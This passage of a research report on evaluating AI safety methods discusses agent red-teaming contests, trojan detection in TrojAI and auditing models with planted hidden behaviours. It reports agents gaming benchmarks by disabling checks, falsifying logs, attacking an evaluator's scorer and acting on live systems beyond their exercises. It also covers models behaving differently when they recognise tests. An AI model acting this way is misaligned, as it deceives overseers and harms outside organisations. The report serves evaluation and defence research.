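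A much larger contest shows that the approach works on frontier models. *CAISI's Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year after the hijacking tests, analyses a public competition run by the company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. We learn little from that alone, because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, and even a one-in-a-thousand weakness would almost certainly have been found. It is more useful to know that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that more capable models were not consistently safer. A contest can therefore produce comparable scores, which is what a sponsor wants from NIST.

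In the competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, but not the other way round. An evaluator could therefore collect attacks that beat the strongest systems in one contest and use them as a fixed, hidden test for the next group. This test would be much harder than a list of old, published attacks, and it would cheaply weed out weak defences before the evaluator pays people to attack the rest. It would not show which of the remaining defences is best. TrojAI's four perfect detectors had also passed the official test, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

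Repeating the contest every year may not produce steady progress either. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress can stall after only a few rounds on dynamic benchmarks, in which researchers alternate between training models and collecting new cases that defeat them. The proof concerns model benchmarks in general, so contests between attackers and defenders may still be useful, but it undermines the assumption that enough rounds will eventually produce a robust defence.

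A sponsor who wanted a NIST round of this kind would have to reverse the order used in TrojAI, where the test models came before the detectors. Performers would have to freeze their software before the attackers made their final attempts. The attackers would also need to know how each defence works. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system, and ask researchers to make their defences easy for outsiders to attack. Performers would therefore have to give their software to the attackers as well as to NIST. The published score would have to state how many people attacked the software, for how long and with what access, because a low attack success rate could otherwise simply mean that nobody tried very hard.

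## Systems that recognise the test or tamper with it

The attackers in the previous section were people. With a frontier model, the evaluator also has to think about how the system under test will respond to the test. A speech recogniser turns sound into text in the same way whether or not anybody is scoring it. A frontier model reads its instructions, often has tools for running code and searching the web, and may pick up on signs that it is in a test. This leads to three problems, which people often run together:

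- Test contamination: the answers were in the model's training data, which is the problem that AITE's hidden data are meant to prevent.
- Score exploitation: the model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by switching off the check that would have caught its mistake.
- Evaluation awareness: the model recognises that it is in a test, and may then behave differently from how it would in real use.

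A sequestered test set prevents contamination as long as developers don't see the questions. It does little about score exploitation, which depends on faults in the task or the scoring rather than on having seen the answers. It doesn't prevent evaluation awareness either, because an unpublished question can still look like a test question.

### Cheating in the NIST centre's own tests

In late 2025 the NIST centre, then called CAISI, searched transcripts of its past AI agent tests for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how CAISI used a tool based on language models for the search, after which human reviewers checked every successful case. CAISI counted a solution as cheating if it exploited a gap between what a task was supposed to measure and how the evaluator had implemented it. The definition did not depend on whether the model intended to cheat,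 because the score is wrong either way.

The search covered three benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, each with a secret string to find. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix real past bugs in open-source software. In CVE-Bench, they must attack a test server through a specific known vulnerability.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
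| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code only to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench | Crashed the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

The highest rate was on CVE-Bench, which CAISI ran in a non-public version with some private tasks. Secrecy made no difference because the scoring program only checked whether the server had gone down, and a few tasks had loopholes that several models found. The answers to Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, were available online. CAISI calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from training-data contamination because it can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model. A hidden test set prevents it only if the agent can't reach the answers. CAISI had accidentally left one Cybench answer in a configuration file, and agents found it.

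The averages are low, but rates differed between models. All five successful cases of disabled checks or test-specific code on SWE-bench Verified came from one of the five models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, and made up 1% of its 498 tasks. Ranking the models by score would therefore have given o4-mini a small advantage for breaking the rules. Failed attempts were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded.

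These models are now old, and the problem may grow with capability. CAISI's *Background* cites work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models tended only weakly to exploit loopholes more often when they reasoned for longer, and that the effect varied a lot between models.

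The remedies are mostly the kind of maintenance that NIST has done on its datasets since TREC. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes moving coding tests fully offline and limiting internet access in cybersecurity tests to software installation and a list of approved sites. It also recommends clearer rules and extra scoring checks hidden from the agent. Each fix has a drawback. For example, an agent without internet access may do worse than it would in an ordinary job. A new model may also find a loophole that its predecessors missed, so evaluators have to repeat the search for every model, even if the test has not changed.

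### The evaluator as a target

In 2026 several models under test went much further than exploiting a scoring rule. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had begun to cooperate during a cybersecurity benchmark in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

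*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but the outside partner that built the test environments had left them connected by mistake.

Government evaluators face this risk too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing that August, in which the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

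An evaluator therefore has to assume that the system under test may try to use or change the scorer, answer key, logs and network. Logs matter especially because they are the evidence for the score. In the OpenAI case, agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only on a small scale. The evaluator needs a second record that the agent cannot access, and someone has to check that the network is closed rather than rely on a statement in the prompt.

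Faulty questions also do more damage than they used to. An impossible item in a translation test only adds noise to the scores, but an impossible task can lead an agent to look for ways to cheat. In the OpenAI case, many of the agents that did so had been given an impossible task by accident. NIST would have to check that each task has a legitimate solution before giving it to an agent that will keep trying for hours.

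NIST built the TrojAI harness for trojan detectors. A detector follows a procedure that its developers wrote, so they could explain anything odd it did, but an agent may do something odd that nobody wrote or expected. The harness cut network access, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But a frontier model often runs on its developer's servers and needs tools to do realistic work, so an evaluator can't simply disconnect everything.

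This objection does not apply to every kind of safety research. If a performer builds a tool that examines a stored model without letting it act, the model is still a file, as it was in TrojAI. Score exploitation is also a small risk for AITE as long as a model can only return an answer, such as a number for a quantum dot. Recognising that question as a test does not help the model answer it correctly. A model could still underperform deliberately, but test awareness is a greater threat to tests of how a model tends to behave, because the model may be able to identify which answer looks good.

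### How often models recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this for 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance. A question that works well on one model may work badly on another, so they used a fifth of the data to choose the best set of questions for each model.

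The models' ROC-AUC at telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model tested from each of the three closed-model developers scored higher than its predecessors, and Opus 4.6 has had several successors.

These figures have two limitations. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on awareness than to how often a model would recognise a test unprompted in the middle of a task. They also had to take their examples of real use from public collections, which differ from any developer's actual traffic. Every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Some of the apparent test recognition may therefore be a response to writing style.

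How often models mention being tested without being asked varies far more. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluations in up to a third of runs in some of its tests, as cited by Li and colleagues. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models on an honesty benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, with a ROC-AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

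*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates, between about 13% and 52%, for open-weight models on benchmarks of harmful requests. Such requests are probably easier to recognise as tests than questions about honesty are, so a model has no single rate of recognising tests.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. An independent evaluator in NIST's position could run a round correctly and still have no score it was willing to publish.

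### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and the evidence on that is less clear. The clearest effects come from experiments that tell the model outright that it is being evaluated. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* tested a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) which said that safety researchers were about to review the response. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse. In the cases compared, neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning.

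*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how test awareness can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A model may refuse because it has recognised a safety test, or comply because it takes the request to be hypothetical.

It is harder to show what happens when nobody tells the model whether it is being tested. One approach is steering, in which researchers adjust a model's activations while it runs. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses results from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This suggests that the model behaved well because it recognised the test, but suppressing those features could also have weakened its good behaviour directly.

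Feng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in QwQ-32B, an open-weight model. They found 5,000 neurons whose activity differed when the model mentioned a test, and held that activity at its usual level for other text. Mentions of testing nearly disappeared, and refusals of harmful requests fell too. But the loss of mentions accounted for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. When they preserved the part of the neurons' output that contributes directly to refusal, the fall shrank by about half. Some of the remaining fall may come from suppressing awareness of testing that the model does not put into words, though the experiment cannot establish how much.

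The incident with Claude Mythos 5, the most serious of Anthropic's four, also shows that a model's statements are a poor guide to its actions. During it, the model mostly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic replayed one decision with stronger evidence that the target was real, the share of replies acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real reliably stopped the model from continuing by the same route.

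Simulated versions of the exercise gave a different result for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs respectively, but only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. An evaluator could read these runs as harmless play in a simulation, or as a warning about what the models might do if they mistook a real system for a simulated one. The second reading is hard to dismiss because of Anthropic's own incidents.

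### Why a larger test does not help

Suppose a model behaves unsafely in a share p of real cases, and in a share q of cases that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share r of the test cases and treats the others as real, the expected score is:

rq + (1 − r)p

This figure is too low by r(p − q). The error does not depend on the number of test cases, so adding more cases of the same kind cannot reduce it. By contrast, a larger hidden test does reduce the error from overfitting to a leaderboard.

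If the true unsafe rate is 5%, but the model recognises 80% of the test cases and behaves unsafely in only 0.5% of those, the expected score is 1.4%. Increasing the test from 1,000 cases to 100,000 narrows the usual 95% margin from about 0.7 points either way to about 0.07, but the expected score is still 1.4%.

The error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models never misbehave when they recognise a test. The first is unsafe in 4% of real cases and recognises 20% of the tests, so it scores 3.2%. The second is unsafe in 6% of real cases but recognises 90% of the tests, so it scores 0.6%. NIST made translation scores comparable by giving systems the same hidden inputs, but that doesn't help here because one model recognises more of those inputs as tests than the other does.

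For a research programme, this creates a bad incentive even if every performer is honest. A training method that only makes a model better at recognising tests will improve its safety score, provided the model behaves better when it recognises one. Feng and colleagues found that an open model family, OLMo 3, mentioned evaluation much more often after reinforcement learning, the last stage of its training. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute which found that newer open-weight models mention evaluation more often and that this inflates their measured safety. A sponsor that chose methods by score could therefore fund more methods that make models better at recognising tests.

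If q is higher than p, the model looks worse than it is. NIST cannot apply a standard correction in either case, because the correction requires p, which the test was supposed to measure.

### Better tests and other evidence

The most direct response is to make tests more like real use, which reduces r. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. The institute built this setting on Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to take part in the research.

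That result is reassuring only to the extent that the models believed the company was real, so Souly and colleagues sensibly also tested whether the models could tell the difference. For this, an evaluator needs permission to run the model with tools and a good idea of how people use it, but not access to its internals. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of the model's awareness of being tested next to every safety score, and their method also works through an ordinary programming interface. However, realism is hard to maintain. Anthropic found that messages from simulated people can reveal to a model that it is being tested, because a language model wrote them.

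Transcripts are more useful for detecting cheating than for detecting whether a model recognised the test. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable once they could compare transcripts with each task's intended solution. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), from a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Such a review requires the model's full reasoning, and METR also relied on answers from OpenAI. NIST could publish transcripts for a sample of tasks and keep the rest of the test hidden, as CAISI suggests. But a transcript that doesn't mention the test is weak evidence that the model did not recognise it, given how rarely the models in Heidari and colleagues' study mentioned it.

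Researchers can look inside a model instead of relying on its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is good evidence that the method can work when researchers know what behaviour they are trying to recover. They do not know this for an ordinary frontier model, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the adjustment may change safety behaviour directly.

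Evaluators also need the model's weights, or a developer willing to run the analysis for them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for this access because models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects tests that rely on outputs alone.

Deployment data come closest to removing the problem. In 2025 Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having another model write a new one, so that the request is one a user actually made. Li and colleagues tested how well this disguises where a conversation came from, and found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one being tested. A new model's developer can supply these from its earlier products, but an outside evaluator usually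 can't.

Real conversations also rarely contain the dangerous situations that safety researchers most want to study. Replaying an agent's work requires simulating the systems it acted on. In TrojAI, performers sent their software to NIST to be run on hidden data. For a test on private conversations, NIST would probably have to send its scoring software to the developer instead.

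## Test populations when each case is a costly model

A tool that opens a stored model and searches it for faults gives the model little opportunity to recognise a test or interfere with the scoring. But evaluating such a tool requires an unusual test population, the set of cases on which a method is scored. Each case is a whole model, as in TrojAI, and the evaluator has to know which models are trojaned and which are clean. The evaluator also needs many models, since a detector can easily be right about two or three by guessing.

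Some tools that look inside a model can be tested without a population of models. Heidari and colleagues used a linear probe to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The probe classified each prompt, so a single model could supply thousands of cases. However, the resulting score applies only to that model. A claim that a technique will work on new models still requires testing it on a population of models.

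### From thousands of models to two dozen

TrojAI's 19,264 models came in rounds of very different sizes. The four image classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021 had between 1,200 and 1,584 models each, while the language-model round of April 2024 had 24. Reese and colleagues give the counts for every round, including these:

| Round | Type of model | Public training models | Models in each hidden set | Total |
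|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifier | 1,000 | 100 | 1,200 |
| December 2020 | Image classifier | 1,008 | 288 | 1,584 |
| March 2021 | Classifier for the sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 504 | 2,664 |
| April 2024 | Language model | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| August 2024 | Malware classifier | 120 | 462 | 1,044 |
| October 2024 | Language model that follows instructions | 11 | 136 | 147 |

The number of models fell because the models grew larger. The 24 language models of April 2024 take up 305 gigabytes, compared with 123 for all 1,200 image classifiers of June 2020. The programme was not winding down, since in August 2024 the evaluators still produced over a thousand small malware classifiers. It deliberately released fewer training models over time to encourage detectors that need less data, but this does not explain why a hidden test had only 12 models.

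The number of training models in the April 2024 round is uncertain. Reese and colleagues list 12, while NIST's documentation page for the round, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, lists 2, both trojaned. The round had two revisions, which may account for the difference. Both sources list 12 test models.

The counts also leave out 28,235 models that the evaluators made but did not use, some because they missed the accuracy requirements and some because there were more than needed. That is about three unused models for every two that went into a round. The extra work hardly matters for small text classifiers, which made up more than half of the unused models, but it would matter a great deal for large language models.

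No model in TrojAI had more than nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The evaluators made all the language models by fine-tuning, or further training, existing ones on new data, because training even these fairly small models from scratch would have taken too much computing. Reese and colleagues list larger frontier models among the areas the programme did not cover.

Suppose, for illustration, that training one frontier model costs $100 million. A hidden test of 288 models, as in December 2020, would then cost $28.8 billion, and even a test of 12 would cost $1.2 billion. At a tenth of that price per model, the 288 models would cost nearly $3 billion. An evaluator with $10 million for 288 models could spend about $35,000 on each. No sponsor will pay for hundreds of frontier models to test a detector, so the evaluator has to choose between a tiny population and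 cheaper substitutes.

Running the test also takes machine time. In April 2024 NIST's server allowed a detector 30 minutes per model, or six hours for the whole test. At that rate, one submission tested on 288 models could occupy the same machine for six days.

### How much twelve models can prove

If a detector classifies 12 out of 12 models correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on further models of the same kind runs from about 74% to 100%. The lower end is the accuracy p at which a perfect score would happen 2.5% of the time, so p¹² = 0.025. For a detector that classifies 288 out of 288 correctly, the lower end is about 99%. A detector with a true accuracy of 90% has a 28% chance of a perfect score on 12 models and practically no chance on 288.

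The false alarm rate is even harder to estimate, because only 6 of the 12 models are clean. A detector that flags none of them could still have a false alarm rate of up to 46%. That is far too high for the agency in the earlier example, which needed a very low rate because it found a trojan in only one of every hundred models it received. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 370 clean models and a detector that flagged none of them.

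ROC-AUC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the models. If 6 of 12 models are trojaned, there are 924 ways to choose which 6 rank highest, so a random ranking has a 1 in 924 chance of scoring a perfect 1.0. If 100 teams submitted independent random rankings, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one was perfect. With 288 models, half of them trojaned, there are more than 10⁸⁵ possibilities, so a perfect score by luck is no longer a concern.

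The April 2024 test was probably easy, since four teams had perfect scores and luck is unlikely to explain them all. It used simple call-and-response trojans, in which a fixed phrase in the prompt produces a fixed reply. Reese and colleagues give the example of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". This phrase appeared so often in the fine-tuning data that the trojaned model would complete it whenever it was given the first word, which made the trojan very easy to find. The evaluators later planted subtler trojans, including one that made a model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to it.

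More models of the April kind would have narrowed the confidence interval without revealing this weakness. The October 2024 round shows that a larger population of language models is affordable if the evaluator fine-tunes them. It had 136 test models, enough to give a perfect detector a lower confidence bound of about 97%.

### Populations of questions

NIST has recently developed statistical methods for a related problem, the uncertainty of scores on AI benchmarks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its accuracy on all the similar questions that might have been included. The NIST centre and the Information Technology Laboratory produced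 the publication jointly.

The two measures have different margins of error. Suppose a benchmark has n questions and a model answers each of them m times. If questions vary in difficulty with variance B, and the model's answers to the same question vary with variance W, then the variance of its average score as an estimate of generalised accuracy is roughly:

B/n + W/(nm)

Repeating each question many times makes the second term very small but does not reduce the first, which shrinks only with more questions. The first term drops out for benchmark accuracy because the questions are fixed. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication.

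Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are random draws from a common distribution. They fitted such models to results from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. The method gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from a simple average, with narrower margins of error, but it required more assumptions about the data. It also estimated each question's difficulty, which can help an evaluator find faulty questions.

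This works for AITE, where each case is a question and even the smallest test has hundreds of them. In a test of trojan detectors, each case is a model, so n is the number of models and m is the number of times the detector runs on each. Running a detector 100 times on the same 12 models would show whether it is consistent, but there would still be only 12 cases.

It is also unclear what larger set the 12 models represent. All the models in the April 2024 test were versions of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the confidence interval covers other versions of Llama 2 that NIST might have given the same kind of trojan. It does not apply to other models or other kinds of trojan, and no statistical method can extend it to them from these 12 cases.

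### Fine-tuned models as substitutes

The best answer to the problem of cost is to fine-tune existing frontier models instead of training new ones. This is much cheaper, and the evaluator knows what it has put into each model. One of TrojAI's threats is itself a fine-tuned model. An attacker may download a public model, fine-tune a trojan into it and upload it again under a similar name. A defender against this attack should therefore test on a population of fine-tuned models.

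A team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts tested its detector, BAIT, on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned. Twelve came from TrojAI, and the team fine-tuned another 110 from four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. The last three were OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team fine-tuned each of these through OpenAI's public service on 200 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, while five existing techniques that the team adapted for comparison averaged 0.61.

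This is good evidence that a research team can assemble a population of more than a hundred models, including some commercial models whose weights are secret. But a tool that examines weights cannot be tested on a model available only through an online service. The team also built most of the population itself, which is what NIST's independent tests are supposed to avoid. BAIT did equally well on NIST's hidden models in April 2024, although those had the easy trojans described above.

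Fine-tuning also changes how hard trojans are to detect, and the effect depends on the detection method. Most TrojAI detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, usually without running the model. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the trojan. Reese and colleagues explain that weight analysis has an advantage on fine-tuned models, because the detector can subtract the clean original's weights and examine what changed. For this reason, the evaluators trained models from scratch whenever they had the resources to do so.

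One team's results show how much this matters. It trained a simple linear classifier on the weights of models from TrojAI's September 2022 image round, most of which the evaluators had fine-tuned from public models. The classifier's ROC-AUC was between 0.96 and 1.0, depending on the architecture. The team then tried the same method on four sets of models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, all trained from scratch. It still scored 1.0 on one set, but on two others it scored 0.54 and 0.44, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

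This is because the neurons in a layer can be in any order without affecting what the network computes. Fine-tuned models inherit their order from the original, so the thousandth weight in one corresponds to the thousandth weight in another, but models trained separately have no common order. When the team sorted the weights by size before comparing them, the two poor scores rose to 0.87 and 0.90. But on the fine-tuned models, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the scores, in one case from 1.0 to 0.80. A NIST round would therefore have ranked the unsorted version first if it used fine-tuned models and last if it used models trained from scratch.

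The right test population depends on what the buyer will inspect. A buyer inspecting a modified copy of a public model can compare it with the original. If the buyer is inspecting a new frontier model from its developer, there may be no clean original, and a test on fine-tuned copies will then overstate how well weight analysis works.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Besides triggers, safety researchers want to find out whether a model has hidden aims or habits, such as flattering its users or secretly favouring one country. This search is called alignment auditing, and until recently it had only a handful of test models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 from Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as the largest model in TrojAI.

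Each of the 56 has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it:

- In transcript distillation, they fine-tuned the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed an assistant behaving in the chosen way.
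- In synthetic document training, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented documents which reported that the assistant behaved in that way.
- To make a model secretive, they collected prompts that got it to confess and rewrote its replies. Some models trained only on the rewritten replies. Others also learned from the original confessions as examples of what not to do, and these kept their secrets better.

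The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the target, used whatever extra tools it had for that run, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The auditor made 16 attempts at every target with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings for a text, let the target continue them without the usual chat format, and showed the agent the results. Tools that examined the target's internals did worse. On models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training, five such tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made almost no difference on models trained on transcripts. One tool, which tried to steer the target towards honesty, reduced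 overall success to 22.3%.

The choice of substitute therefore affects which method performs best, as it did with the linear classifier. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents. Its advantage was modest on models trained on transcripts, and largely disappeared when these also had the stronger secrecy training. A sponsor that used only document-trained models would greatly overestimate the tool. Reese and colleagues similarly found that linear probes could detect trojans in language models, but that their performance depended significantly on how the trojan was inserted.

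The benchmark is also effectively smaller than 896 attempts per tool. If the attempts were all independent, the margin of error on the 35.5% would be about 3 percentage points. If success depended entirely on the model, there would be only 56 independent cases and the margin would be about 13 points; if it depended entirely on the behaviour, there would be 14 cases and a margin of about 25 points. Behaviour clearly matters a lot. With conversation alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17. The comparison between tools is more reliable than these margins imply because every tool was tested on the same targets.

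A NIST round would need to add clean models to this design and count wrong guesses in the score. All 56 models have something to find, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor reports a problem in a clean one. An auditor also loses no points for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. That is reasonable for a researcher who will follow up all ten, but not for an official who has to decide whether to install the model. The evaluator would also have to make new models, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released theirs with the training data.

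### Checking that the planted behaviour is there

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the true state of each model. But when an evaluator fine-tunes a behaviour into a model, the training may not work. TrojAI's evaluators therefore measured the strength of each trigger and excluded models in which it was too weak.

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked their models and found that every one showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. A later paper, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), used a stricter test. It describes a way of bringing out hidden behaviour by further training. Before trying this on AuditBench models, the researchers wrote down two criteria. A model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to provoke it, and more often than an ordinary model,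 Qwen3-14B, by a margin whose lower confidence bound was above 20 percentage points.

Only 7 of the 13 models passed. The other six may still have had hidden behaviour, but shown it more rarely or in response to other prompts. An auditor who examined one of the six and reported nothing unusual would lose a point under AuditBench's scoring, and it is debatable whether they should. The new method worked on all seven models that passed, which gives a lower bound of about 59% by the earlier calculation. Stricter checking therefore makes the answer key more reliable but leaves a smaller population.

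### Larger models and unfamiliar ones

Substitutes are useful only if a method that works on them also works on the models people care about, which are usually larger. The TrojAI evidence on size is mixed. A team at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley found that, with the same dataset and type of trigger, its weight analysis became less accurate as models got bigger. A small network has little spare capacity, so a trojan has to change individual weights a lot, whereas a large network can spread the trojan over many tiny changes that look like ordinary variation.

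The team warned against reading too much into this trend. A bigger model gives the detector more features to consider, so the detector needs more training examples, and different architectures are not strictly comparable. Part of the decline may therefore be due to the size of the training population. Another team found that a different detector's accuracy improved by about 10% each time the number of training models grew tenfold. This makes evaluation harder, because as models get bigger, detectors need more examples but populations shrink.

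Trigger inversion held up better. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew, though it takes much more computing and usually relies on the trigger being small and consistent. They expect traditional detection to be infeasible for today's largest language models because there are too many possible inputs and newer attacks are too subtle. The perfect scores of April 2024 are consistent with this because those trojans were so simple.

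Methods were also difficult to transfer between domains. The general idea often carried over, but teams had to do significant work to adapt it from images to text, or from text to game-playing agents. A method could also fail within a single domain. The linear classifier described earlier scored 0.96 on the August 2022 round, in which models had to locate objects in pictures. It scored 0.52 on the next round of the same task, in February 2023, although the team had trained it on models from that round. Another team's trigger inversion detector scored 0.93 on the February round, so the trojans were detectable.

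An evaluator can at least measure the effect of size by planting the same behaviours in models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters from the same family and checking whether a method's score falls as the models get larger. A falling score would be a good reason not to rely on the method, though a level score would not prove that it works on a frontier model. AuditBench provides a start, because it includes versions of its models based on Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, but comparing these with the Llama models would mix up the effect of size with other differences between the two families.

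### Behaviour that nobody planted

Trojans are planted by definition, but many of the faults that worry safety researchers would arise by accident in training, and nobody would have a list of the models that have them. Some of TrojAI's false positives were a mild form of this problem, because clean models had learned shortcuts that worked like triggers. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise cows.

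To find candidates, the evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In some rounds they tended to be the models that the evaluators had trained hardest to resist adversarial examples. The evaluators had used this training partly to make trojaned and clean models easier to tell apart. It may have done the opposite, though the analysis cannot establish cause and effect.

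A follow-up experiment was more reassuring. The evaluators took the September 2022 models, which recognised traffic signs, and searched for small patches that would fool a model when placed on a sign. Some of the patches they found for trojaned models were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. Excluding those patches, clean and trojaned models were about equally easy to fool, and no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans did not appear to distort the programme's scores.

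That conclusion is probably too broad. In the September 2022 round, only 1 of the 108 clean models had been misclassified by half the detectors, so there was hardly any distortion to explain. In the March 2021 sentiment round, the figure was 36 of 252. The experiment searched for patches on images, so it could not have examined those models, which take text as input.

A detector that reacts to natural trojans is finding real faults that nobody planted, which can be seen as encouraging, but the answer key counts each such finding as a false alarm. To reward these discoveries, an evaluator would have to investigate every flagged model and decide whether the fault was serious. The evaluators began developing a method for this, using a classifier of satellite images. They compared its error rates under different conditions. One finding was that its errors on military facilities differed sharply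 between images taken from eight to nine in the morning and those taken at other times. This was exploratory, because they had searched many time windows for the largest difference, but it shows that a systematic search can find faults without a planted answer.

The evaluators also tried to produce a more dangerous fault without planting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI system that behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues other goals once they cannot. The evaluators trained agents in simple simulated worlds where the rewards favoured such a turn, with a signal or another agent acting as the observer, but no turn appeared. They easily planted similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or having the agent imitate examples. Because the worlds were very simple, the failure is weak evidence about frontier models. But it illustrates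 why test populations consist almost entirely of planted cases, which an evaluator can produce on demand.

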